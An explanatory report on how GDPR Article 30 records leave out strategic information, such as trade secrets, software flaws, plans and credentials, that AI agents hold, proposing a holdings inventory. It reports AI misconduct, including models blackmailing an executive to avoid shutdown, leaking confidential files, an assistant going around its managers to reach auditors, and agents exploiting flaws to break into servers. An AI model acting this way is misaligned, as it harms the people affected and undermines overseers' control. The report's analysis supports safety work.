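# Strategic information that personal-data inventories leave uncounted, and how to count and weight what AI agents hold

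## What do personal-data inventories record, and what do they leave out?

Organisations that handle information about people in the European Union must, with some exceptions, keep a register of what they do with it. Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, requires this register, which lawyers call a record of processing activities. The United Kingdom kept the requirement in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

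An Article 30 record covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It need not mention the many things a company knows that relate to no particular person, such as trade secrets, details of its network defences, software flaws and plans for the coming year. Such information is strategic when it is non-public and increases what its holder can do, especially against the wishes of others. The omission matters for AI safety because companies now give software agents access to both kinds of information at once, often in the same folder.

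### AI agents and their holdings

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and file stores. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, a paper for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, collects six definitions from companies and researchers and finds broad agreement that the user sets the task and the agent chooses the method and plans the steps. In one of his examples, a business asks an agent to project the sales of its main product for the next six months, without telling it which files to open. The agent decides that it needs the figures for the past two years and fetches them with a text retriever. If the figures are missing or wrong, it searches other documents.

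The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for it. An agent's holdings are all the information it can draw on at a given time. They include its context, which is the text that the underlying language model reads at each step: the instruction, the documents fetched so far, and the results of earlier actions. They also include memory files, which carry notes from one session to the next, logs of what the agent did, and the contents of databases and shared stores that the agent can query, even if it has not opened them yet. In the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on agents from the UK's data-protection regulator, stakeholders warn that one false item in an agent's memory is likely to affect many later decisions.

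Some writers on AI safety want to limit what agents accumulate. Their reasoning goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argued that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Information is useful in the same general way, and decision theory gives the point an exact form. Suppose an agent must choose an action a, and can first observe some fact x at no cost. Write U for how well the outcome serves the agent's goal. Then, for an agent that reasons correctly,

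Eₓ[ maxₐ E(U | a, x) ] ≥ maxₐ E(U | a).

The left side of the inequality is the expected result of looking before choosing, and the right side is the expected result of choosing without looking. Looking first is at least as good on average, because the agent can always ignore what it saw. This holds whatever goal U stands for, good or bad.

This result concerns only usefulness and does not show that present agents hoard information. Much of the pressure towards larger holdings comes from people. The ICO reports that some stakeholders it consulted favour giving agents wide access from the start, since context helps an agent perform better and personalise its results. Larger holdings are a safety concern either way, because an agent that goes wrong, whether through a mistaken goal, a misread instruction or an outsider's manipulation, can do more damage when it has more to draw on. Capping an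 agent's holdings requires knowing what they are, and the obvious place to start is the personal-data inventory that many organisations already have to keep.

### The fields of an Article 30 record

Article 30 places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When a company runs an agent for its own business, the deployer and the controller will usually be the same company. Take an imaginary pump manufacturer with 400 employees. It deploys an agent to deal with suppliers and gives it the purchasing mailbox, the contract database and a shared drive. The drive also contains the drawings for an unreleased pump, a diagram of the factory network and the prices that the company means to bid next year. The seven fields of Article 30(1) might come out like this:

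| Field in Article 30(1) | The pump maker's entry |
|---|---|
| (a) Name and contact details of the controller and, where they exist, of joint controllers, a representative and the data protection officer | Company name and address; the officer's e-mail |
| (b) Purposes of the processing | Managing supplier orders and disputes |
| (c) Categories of people and categories of personal data | Suppliers' staff and own purchasing staff; names, work contact details, correspondence |
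| (d) Categories of recipients | The firm that hosts the agent; hauliers |
| (e) Transfers outside the EU, with the safeguards in certain cases | United States, where the host has servers |
| (f) Time limits for erasure, where possible | Six years after a contract ends |
| (g) General description of security measures, where possible | Access controls, encryption, staff training |

Every field has its entry, and the drawings, the diagram and the bid prices appear in none of them.

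The record also contains little detail about the personal data itself. Field (c) requires only categories, so "correspondence" could mean forty e-mails or four million. The GDPR requires a count only after something has gone wrong, when a controller reporting a breach under Article 33 must give, where possible, the approximate number of people and records involved. Article 30 also has no field for the system or folder that holds the data, because each entry describes an activity, such as "managing supplier orders", and can cover both a mailbox and a drive. Nor is there a field for what a holder could do with the data. The closest is the purpose field, but it records only the controller's intended use, and a mailbox full of suppliers' correspondence could be used equally well to commit a convincing fraud against those suppliers.

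Field (g) is a small exception, since even a general description of security measures has some value to an attacker. But it concerns the protection of personal data, and an entry such as "encryption, access controls" reveals little. A processor, a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf, keeps a shorter record under Article 30(2), covering names, categories of processing, transfers and security measures. The firm that hosts the pump maker's agent would probably be a processor. Both controllers and processors must show their records to the data-protection authority on request.

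The record can serve its purpose despite these omissions. In the *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, EDPB chair Anu Talus described the record as a useful tool for meeting other duties, such as transparency and the rights of the people concerned. A company that has to write a privacy notice, or answer someone who asks what it does with her data, needs to know purposes and categories much more than the number of files.

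AI agents make even personal data hard to inventory. The ICO warns that future agents may process information beyond what their developers anticipated, seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, or use existing information for a new purpose. Agents can also infer new personal information at scale. An entry that was accurate at deployment may therefore misstate what the agent holds a month later, and nothing in the record's format would reveal the change.

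### Special categories as a ranking

The GDPR ranks personal data by sensitivity, but only coarsely. Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 10 separately restricts data on criminal convictions and offences, and all other personal data falls into one ordinary class.

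The list is closed, and the European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* points out that it includes sexual orientation but not gender identity. The ICO notes that an agent whose purpose has nothing to do with special category data may still infer such data and use it in a decision. For example, an agent could guess that somebody is ill from a series of ordinary messages about missed shifts.

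The ranking measures possible harm to the person described. A warehouse worker's union membership ranks above the finance director's password, although the password is normally personal data too, because it belongs to a named individual. That order makes sense for protecting people from discrimination, but it would be a bad guide to what an agent can do, because the password may give access to the payroll, while the union membership doesn't give access to any system.

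### The edges of personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data broadly as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, but each part of that definition limits what counts.

The term "natural person" excludes companies, so a limited company's turnover and general enquiries address are not personal data. Its sales director's work e-mail address is personal data, and a sole trader's turnover usually is too, because it relates to the trader. Two spreadsheets of customer revenue with the same columns can therefore differ in legal status depending on who the customers are.

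Many files mix personal and non-personal data. The pump maker's network diagram, for example, may label each segment with the name of the technician who maintains it. The names are personal data, but the layout of the network is not. A 2018 EU regulation on the free flow of non-personal data applied to the non-personal part of such mixed sets, and left the GDPR's application unchanged where the two parts were inextricably linked. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission presented in November 2025, would repeal that regulation. This would make little difference to what the record contains, because even where the GDPR governs the whole diagram, field (c) requires only the categories of personal data in it, and the entry would read "names of IT staff".

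In *EDPS v SRB* (4 September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice treated a personal opinion as information "relating to" the person who expresses it. On that reasoning, an engineer's candid memo about the weakest point of a control system is the engineer's personal data. Some strategic information therefore falls within Article 30, but it is recorded under a heading such as "staff correspondence", which does not indicate the memo's subject.

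The same case concerned pseudonymised data, the hardest kind to classify, in which codes replace names and somebody keeps the key. The Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the Board could link back to the commenters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Board should have told the commenters about Deloitte. The Court held that whether pseudonymised data is personal depends on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the person. It judged the Board's duty to inform from the Board's position when it collected the comments, and the Board had the key. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's note, concludes that the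 same data may be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic means of identification.

### The definition in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission wanted to write this relative approach into the definition. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes three sentences that the proposal would add to Article 4(1). Under them, information would not be personal data for an entity that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another entity can identify the person or a possible later recipient could.

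The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took a different approach in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026 and announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. According to Lewis Silkin, the amendment is a new Article 25a, which reflects *EDPS v SRB*. Germany had asked for more. In its March 2026 comments, printed in the Council's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), it said that putting the judgment into the operative text was crucial, and it wanted a matching rule in Article 4.

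The campaign group noyb finds the Council's text less reassuring than the lawyers do. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's view that the text narrows the definition in substance, and that user IDs, tracking IDs, IP addresses and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. How much the two readings differ depends on how often the holder of such a code can truthfully say that it cannot identify the person behind it. In noyb's view, companies would largely decide that for themselves.

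None of this is law yet, although the judgment already applies. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) described that position as still pending on 24 November 2026.

The duty to keep a record covers only personal data, so narrowing the definition of personal data leaves more unrecorded. In a hypothetical case from the European Law Blog, a company receives detailed records of people's activities with codes in place of names. If it cannot identify anyone, it can argue that the GDPR does not apply to its use of the records. If that argument held, the company would no longer need an Article 30 entry for them. But if the file showed the movements of a million of a competitor's customers, it would still reveal as much about the competitor as before.

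The Commission's draft recital, reproduced in the March working paper of the Council of the EU, relies on the Court's case law to exclude a means of identification that the law prohibits or that would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. An AI agent with a browser and a second dataset may need very little time, money or labour to identify someone. A coded file could therefore become personal data in a company's hands on the day the company connects its agent to a new database. If the company's record had no entry for the file until then, nothing in the record would prompt anyone to notice the change.

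### Omnibus IV and the exemption for smaller organisations

A separate reform reduces the number of organisations that keep full records. The original Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless their processing is likely to pose a risk to people, is more than occasional, or includes special categories of data or criminal records. Even small employers run a payroll every month, so few are fully exempt. Talus conceded in the EDPB notice that the exemption "did not always achieve its goal".

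The Commission's Omnibus IV proposal of May 2025 would have raised the limit to 750 employees. Negotiators for Parliament and Council agreed on a final figure of 1,000 in June 2026, in the text published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026). An organisation below the limit must keep a record only for a specific activity that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, or that is a core activity of the sort that requires a data protection officer, such as large-scale monitoring of individuals. Using special category data no longer triggers the duty by itself. A recital gives the example of data that employers need under employment and social security law, whose use would not always pose a high risk.

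Entrevue's *European Union* reports that Parliament adopted the package on 24 November 2026, and Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises de moins de 1 000 salariés* (2026) confirms the limit of 1,000 employees. The Council must still formally approve it. The regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication in the EU's Official Journal, and the 250-employee rule applies until then. Roccia's earlier forecast in *A view from Brussels*, that the change would take effect over the summer, was too early.

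Roccia, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expects the reform to change "barely anything". Companies must still work out which of their activities are high-risk, many must still appoint a data protection officer, and many will go on keeping records because they find them useful. She is probably right about companies that already have a well-kept record, but a company setting up its first agents has less reason to start one.

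The limit also counts only employees, which matters for agents. Omnibus IV creates a class of "small mid-cap" companies with fewer than 1,000 staff and either a turnover of at most €200 million or a balance sheet of at most €172 million. In July 2025 the EDPB and the EDPS recommended that the exemption refer to the new definitions, so that the financial ceilings would apply. The text agreed by the negotiators puts the definitions in Article 4 but does not apply the ceilings to the exemption. A software firm with 300 employees, several thousand agents and a turnover in the billions would qualify. Headcount was always a rough measure of how much data an organisation handles, and it becomes less accurate as agents take over employees' work.

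With 400 employees, the pump maker would probably no longer have to keep an entry for the supplier agent. The record never included the drawings and bid prices, and it could now also lose the entry showing an activity that involved suppliers' correspondence.

### Data-protection guidance on agents

Regulators and privacy specialists have begun to write about agents, but their analysis covers only personal data. The ICO's chapter discusses purpose limitation, data minimisation, special categories, transparency and accuracy as they apply to personal information. It expressly excludes job losses, environmental effects, competition and "collective disempowerment", the last of which is close to a concern of writers on AI safety. Berrick discusses screenshots of a user's browser that could reveal intimate details, and activity logs that may count as personal data. He observes that agents may be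 most valuable when they use highly sensitive material such as a person's e-mail, calendar or investments. He also describes a sales agent that searches company documents for two years of revenue figures, but he uses it to illustrate autonomy, and the data-protection analysis that follows concerns information about individuals.

This omission follows from the purpose of data-protection law, which is to give effect to a right that individuals hold. An authority set up to enforce that law can act only where someone's personal data is at stake, and a manufacturer that lets an AI agent read its own blueprints infringes nobody's privacy. The mandate is also limited for good reason. If it covered all information, a privacy regulator could inspect every business plan and laboratory notebook in the country, with no individual's right to justify it.

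The ICO's mandate limits what its guidance can achieve, as data minimisation shows. The ICO tells organisations not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. It compares managing that access to the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which each user or program gets only the access its task requires. This advice would suit any kind of information, but Article 5 of the GDPR makes it a legal duty only for personal data. The pump maker could comply by masking the names in its suppliers' correspondence, one of the measures the ICO mentions, and leave the agent's access to the drawings, the network diagram and the bid prices unchanged.

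## Which kinds of non-personal information give an AI agent power?

The pump maker's agent can read the drawings, the network diagram and the bid prices, and how much that matters depends on what it could do with them. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Formal versions of the idea average an agent's prospects over many possible goals, so an item that helps with only one of them adds little power, however much its owner values it. The pump maker's casting records may be very valuable to the company, but they help with hardly anything except making pumps.

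Information can add to power by showing which of the actions already open to an agent will work best. The inequality about looking before choosing covers that case. Information can also open actions that were out of reach, as a password does. If A is the set of actions an agent can take without an item, and A⁺ is the larger set it can take with the item, then

max over a in A⁺ of E(U | a) ≥ max over a in A of E(U | a),

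because the agent can still choose anything in A. The border between the two cases is not quite sharp, since an agent could in theory type the right password by luck. But a random password of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so in practice the action is closed to anyone who lacks it.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable measures to protect it. EU and US law both use versions of these three conditions. The pump maker's drawing of its unreleased impeller (the rotating part that moves the water) meets them as long as the company restricts access to it.

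With the drawing, a competitor could copy the part without repeating years of tests, or design a better pump. Records of failed designs can qualify too, because they help a rival avoid the same failures. The drawing is less directly useful to an AI agent, which cannot cast metal and would first have to find a factory or a buyer. But an agent that finds secret software, such as the code of a pricing program, may be able to run it within minutes.

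Publication ends a trade secret. If the pump maker applies for a patent, the patent office will normally publish the application after 18 months. Selling the pump also reveals the shape of the impeller, which a competitor can measure, though perhaps not the heat treatment of the metal. After publication, anybody can make the part from the drawing, so holding it no longer gives an advantage. If the maker then redesigns the pump, there is also less reason to make the part from the old drawing.

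AI agents make it harder to tell when a trade secret has stopped being secret. In Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), two specialists from the law firm Venable point out that many agent systems keep memory, logs and embeddings, which are numerical versions of text that software can search. A design document that an employee pastes in once can resurface in later outputs or pass to other tools. They argue that a company can lose secrecy when a system keeps and reuses material this way, even if nobody trains a model on it. They cite *Waymo v. Uber*, in which, by their account, the court treated the mixing of Waymo's vehicle designs into Uber's engineering work as irreparable harm.

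### Security architecture details and vulnerability knowledge

Security architecture details describe how a computer system is built and defended, and include network diagrams, settings and file lists. Vulnerability knowledge is knowledge of a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. Both help an intruder, but architecture details describe the system as its owner intended it, while a vulnerability is a point where the system departs from that intention.

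Suppose the pump maker's diagram shows that the supplier portal, a website where suppliers upload invoices, is on the same part of the network as the machines that control the casting line. An intruder with the diagram would know which server to attack and which routes the company monitors. Without it, the intruder would have to probe the network, which takes time and may set off alarms. The diagram alone does not give access to any of these systems.

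Suppose that a security tester's report in the same folder notes that the portal will run any script a supplier uploads in place of an invoice. An agent that reads this and can reach the portal can run its own commands on the server. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which the company's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

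The US government's scheme for marking sensitive but unclassified documents has a category broad enough to cover both the diagram and the report. The National Archives' *Information Systems Vulnerability Information* defines it as information that could harm information systems if unprotected. This definition helps officials decide which documents to protect, but it is less useful for judging what an agent can do, because the diagram and the report contribute to an attack in different ways and different events make them useless.

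A network diagram goes out of date slowly, because only a redesign makes it useless and companies seldom rebuild a whole network at once. A patch can remove a software flaw in an afternoon, but only on the machines where it is installed. Releasing the patch can even increase the danger for a while, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program may work out where the flaw was. Once the flaw is public, knowledge of it no longer counts as strategic information, which has to be non-public, but it can still be used against every unpatched machine. An inventory limited to non-public information would leave it out, though this matters less than it seems because any agent with a browser could look the flaw up.

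### Operational plans

An operational plan is information about what an organisation intends to do, when, and with what resources. The pump maker's bid prices are an example, and in a simple case it is easy to calculate how useful they are to a rival.

Suppose a water company will award a contract to the lowest bidder. A rival could do the work for €850,000, and it believes that the pump maker's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between €900,000 and €1.1 million. If the rival bids b million euros within that range, its expected profit in millions is

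(b − 0.85) × (1.1 − b) / 0.2.

The first factor is the profit from winning, and the rest is the probability that the pump maker's price is higher. Without knowing that price, a rival's best bid is €975,000, which wins with a probability of 62.5% and earns about €78,000 on average. A rival that knows the price can bid one euro less and win every time, earning about €150,000 on average. Knowing the price is therefore worth roughly €72,000 to the rival the day before the deadline and nothing for that contract the day after, although the rival can still learn something about costs and margins from old bids.

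An agent can disclose such a figure without any harmful intent. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models negotiating for someone withhold information the other side could exploit. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. A private tenant's budget is also personal data, but a company's upper limit for a factory lease would be just as useful to the other side, and no Article 30 record would include it.

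### Items that fit more than one category

Many files hold more than one kind of strategic information. The control program of the new pump is a trade secret because competitors would pay for it. Its source code also contains the checks that decide who may change the pump's speed remotely, so an attacker could use it to learn how the pump is protected. If a programmer has noted in a comment that one check fails when a field is empty, the file also holds vulnerability knowledge.

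A practical way to separate these uses is to ask what would end each one. If the company published the code, it would lose the trade secret, but more people would have the map. If it rewrote the access checks, the old map would mislead an attacker, but the rest of the program would keep its commercial value. Because different events end the two uses, an inventory should give the file both labels.

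The weekly rota of the factory's security guards is personal data, because it shows where named people will be and when. It is also an operational plan, because it shows that one guard covers the main gate on Sunday nights. Removing the names would solve much of the privacy problem, but a burglar could still learn just as much from the rota. Once the week is over, the plan is out of date but the rota is still personal data, and a column for sick leave would make part of it special category data.

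A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission. Credentials need separate treatment because they are useful only for what the system allows their bearer to do, and they reveal nothing about a design, a defence or an intention. The key that the supplier portal uses to query the contract database belongs to a program and relates to nobody, so it falls outside Article 30. The finance director's password might open the same database with the same permissions, but it relates to a person. Some keys are harder to classify, such as one that a developer created under his own name and that a backup program has used ever since. Whether or not a key relates to a person, an agent holding it can do whatever the account's permissions allow until the key expires or the owner revokes it.

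### The direct route from a flaw or a plan to an action

A good argument supports the claim that strategic information confers the most power. An agent that knows of a flaw in the supplier portal can exploit it with a single request, without deceiving or pressuring anyone. The same request works at any hour and on every other server that runs the same faulty software. Personal data usually has its effect through a person, who may hesitate, ring a colleague or call the police.

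Control of a computer is also useful for many goals. An agent that can run commands on a server may be able to copy files, send messages, look for more credentials or use the machine's processing capacity. This is close to the definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and few facts about a single person are useful for as many.

Operational plans fit the argument less well. The bid price is useful without deceiving anyone, but only to somebody who can submit a bid. A plan to switch off network monitoring for maintenance on Saturday gives no access by itself, but it makes an attack through a known flaw much safer for the attacker. Trade secrets in the form of drawings or recipes are the least direct source of power, because using them requires a manufacturer.

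### Impersonation and blackmail with personal data

One objection to the claim is that people in an organisation can do nearly everything a server can do, and can also authorise payments. An agent with access to the purchasing mailbox could learn that a supplier's account manager writes short, friendly messages, that she always deals with the same payments clerk, and that an invoice for €48,000 falls due on Friday. The agent could then write to the clerk in her style and ask for the payment to go to a new bank account. This fraud requires no software flaw and no tool beyond e-mail. An impostor can also use personal data to obtain a credential, for example by giving a help desk an employee's date of birth and staff number and asking for a new password. This takes longer than an attack through the portal and may fail if the help desk is careful, but it can give access to the same server.

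Blackmail has had the most attention from AI safety researchers. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which models acting as agents in fictional companies faced threats to their goals or continued operation. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* describes the best-known scenario. Claude Opus 4 had access to the e-mail system of an invented company, Summit Bridge, and was instructed to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions. It read messages indicating that the company would shut it down, and others suggesting that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an extramarital affair. The model often responded by threatening to reveal the affair. The highest rate was 96%, for Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

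Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that frontier models in the 2025 work also passed confidential files to a competitor in a corporate espionage scenario. Models in these simulations therefore misused both personal and strategic information, with little more than an e-mail account.

The blackmail rate measures how often a model made a threat, but not how much power the secret gave it, because Kyle Johnson did not exist and could not give in. The model could threaten to reveal the affair, but it had a reason to do so only because it had also read about the planned shutdown. A record of personal data would have covered the affair at most, because the shutdown was an operational plan.

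Anthropic reports that its later models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, never engage in blackmail in this evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, also found no harmful actions in an outside replication, which ran the blackmail and espionage scenarios 48 times in total on four newer models from three companies. Only 24 of those runs tested blackmail, so the true blackmail rate could still be as high as about 12%, assuming all four models share the same rate. In the twelve blackmail runs that used the paper's own prompt, the models hit a length limit before they had finished declining. *Narration-of-Thought* attributes the absence of harmful actions to the scenarios being well known, which has given developers plenty of time to train against them.

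Anthropic's own research gives some support to that suspicion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas that resembled the tests. Training on examples of a model simply declining to misbehave reduced average misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the model in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on close copies of a test did not reduce misconduct in a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such copies, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical problems worked better, though these looked nothing like the tests.

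The later scores are therefore good evidence that current Claude models will not blackmail Kyle Johnson, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a different secret in a different company. They do not measure what the secret makes possible, since an outsider who took over the agent's instructions could still learn of the affair from the mailbox.

### Personal data and AI persuasion

Using personal data to tailor arguments to each listener, which many people fear AI systems will do, had only a small effect on persuasion in the largest test of the idea. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 models about political issues. They rated their agreement with a set of statements on a percentage scale before and after the conversation.

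The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with such opinions and nine further facts, including age, gender and party. In the third method, a separate scoring model used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so the gain from personalisation was roughly the size of that associated with one or two more claims.

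Other studies disagree about how much personalisation helps. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, and large studies that found little gain from personalisation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts Hackenburg's small effect with earlier work in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, which suggests that inaccurate personal data can be worse than none.

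In a follow-up study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes of opinion predict what people do. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, neither significant). The figure of 0.43 points for personalisation concerns opinions, so it may not carry over to actions such as signing a petition or paying an invoice. The researchers list personalised against generic messages among the comparisons that need a behavioural test.

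The second follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that models instructed to provide information were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

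An agent can therefore be very persuasive while knowing almost nothing about the person it is talking to, though most of the effect wears off. This weakens the case for treating personal data as a major source of power, at least over opinions. But the largest study used personal details such as age and party, which reveal much less than a mailbox would. A mailbox might show that someone is in debt or about to lose his job, and nobody has run an equally large test with facts of that kind. The frauds and threats described earlier also work differently, because they depend on one specific fact that makes a lie credible or a threat effective.

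### How the order changes with goals and tools

Suppose the pump maker's agent has gone wrong and is pursuing some goal against the company's wishes. What it could do with each item depends heavily on its tools:

| Item | Agent that can only send e-mail | Agent that can also run code on the company network |
|---|---|---|
| Impeller drawing | Offer it to a competitor | Much the same |
| Network diagram | Pass it to an attacker | Choose targets and avoid monitoring |
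| Flaw in the supplier portal | Pass it to an attacker | Run commands on the server |
| Next year's bid price | Tip off a rival | Much the same |
| A manager's secret | Threaten the manager | Much the same |
| Machine key to the contract database | Pass it to an attacker | Read or change contracts |

The agent with only e-mail would probably get most from the manager's secret or the bid price. With network access, the flaw and the machine key become the most useful items, though neither item has changed. Usefulness also depends on the agent's goals. An agent trying to avoid a shutdown may gain more from the secret of the manager who decides on the shutdown than from any number of drawings, and an agent trying to win a tender needs the price.

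A simulation by Lynch and colleagues shows how restricting an agent's tools changes what it can do with the same records. An assistant based on Claude Opus 4.5 held confidential files suggesting that its company had published a misleading safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter, it tried to e-mail outside auditors but could not. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and explained how she might pass it on. The researchers were looking for failures of this kind, so the case is little evidence of how common they are. But without the e-mail tool, the assistant could do nothing with the files unless a person agreed to help.

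Averaging power over many goals removes much of its dependence on any particular goal, so a defender of ranking by category could argue that a special case like the shutdown should carry little weight. But power would still depend on the agent's tools and vary widely within each category. A strict ranking would require every flaw to give an agent more power than any personal secret does, and a flaw in an unconnected test machine gives it almost none. Huang and colleagues meet the same difficulty in negotiations, where they treat whether a disclosure is exploitable as dependent on the interests of the person the agent represents and the other side's ability to profit from it.

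The claim that the four categories confer the most power is therefore too broad. A narrower claim is plausible. For an agent that can run code and reach other systems, working credentials and unpatched flaws probably give more power than anything else of similar size in its files, because the agent can use them without anybody's cooperation. Trade secrets and operational plans do not generally give more power than personal data. None of the experiments compared the categories directly, so even the narrower claim is inferred from how each kind of item works.

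## What did AI agents hold in the incidents of 2026?

Two incidents in 2026 give some direct evidence of what information agents obtain in practice. In June, an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The tables below compare two hypothetical lists for each incident. The first, a personal-data inventory, follows the model of an Article 30 record. The second, a holdings inventory, lists every item an agent holds, with its category, source, location and weight. The tables leave out the weights because they need a separate method.

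### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, which administers it, ran a public portal where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

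OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but the tabled documents put it a month earlier.

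OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent had then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. It also told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics.

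| What the agent obtained | Personal-data inventory | Holdings inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Health statistics | No entry | Aggregate figures, partly non-public, from the portal |
| Parts of program files and settings | No entry | Security architecture details of a government server |
| List of files | No entry | Security architecture details of the same server |
| A way to make the server run instructions | No entry | Vulnerability knowledge, usable until the owner fixes the flaw |

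The location for all four entries would be OpenAI's records of the run, since the company was able to reconstruct the episode weeks later.

On this account, the personal-data inventory would be empty. The items in the other list differ greatly in what they make possible. The statistics help someone who studies drug spending, and the files and settings might help an attacker plan. Only the flaw let the agent do something on the server that the server's owner had ruled out, and the test file shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it.

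Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. That is a reasonable judgment about the statistics, but whether it also applies to the flaw depends on what else the server could reach. Information Age describes the portal as standalone, and Cyprus Mail reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network. If that is right, control of the server led to little else.

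The government needed OpenAI's help to reach even this judgment. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, three months after the break-in.

### Discovery and notification

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At least 29 days later, on 10 September, the company e-mailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the agency informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail arrived, and Albanese announced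 it on 24 September.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to members of the Australian parliament.

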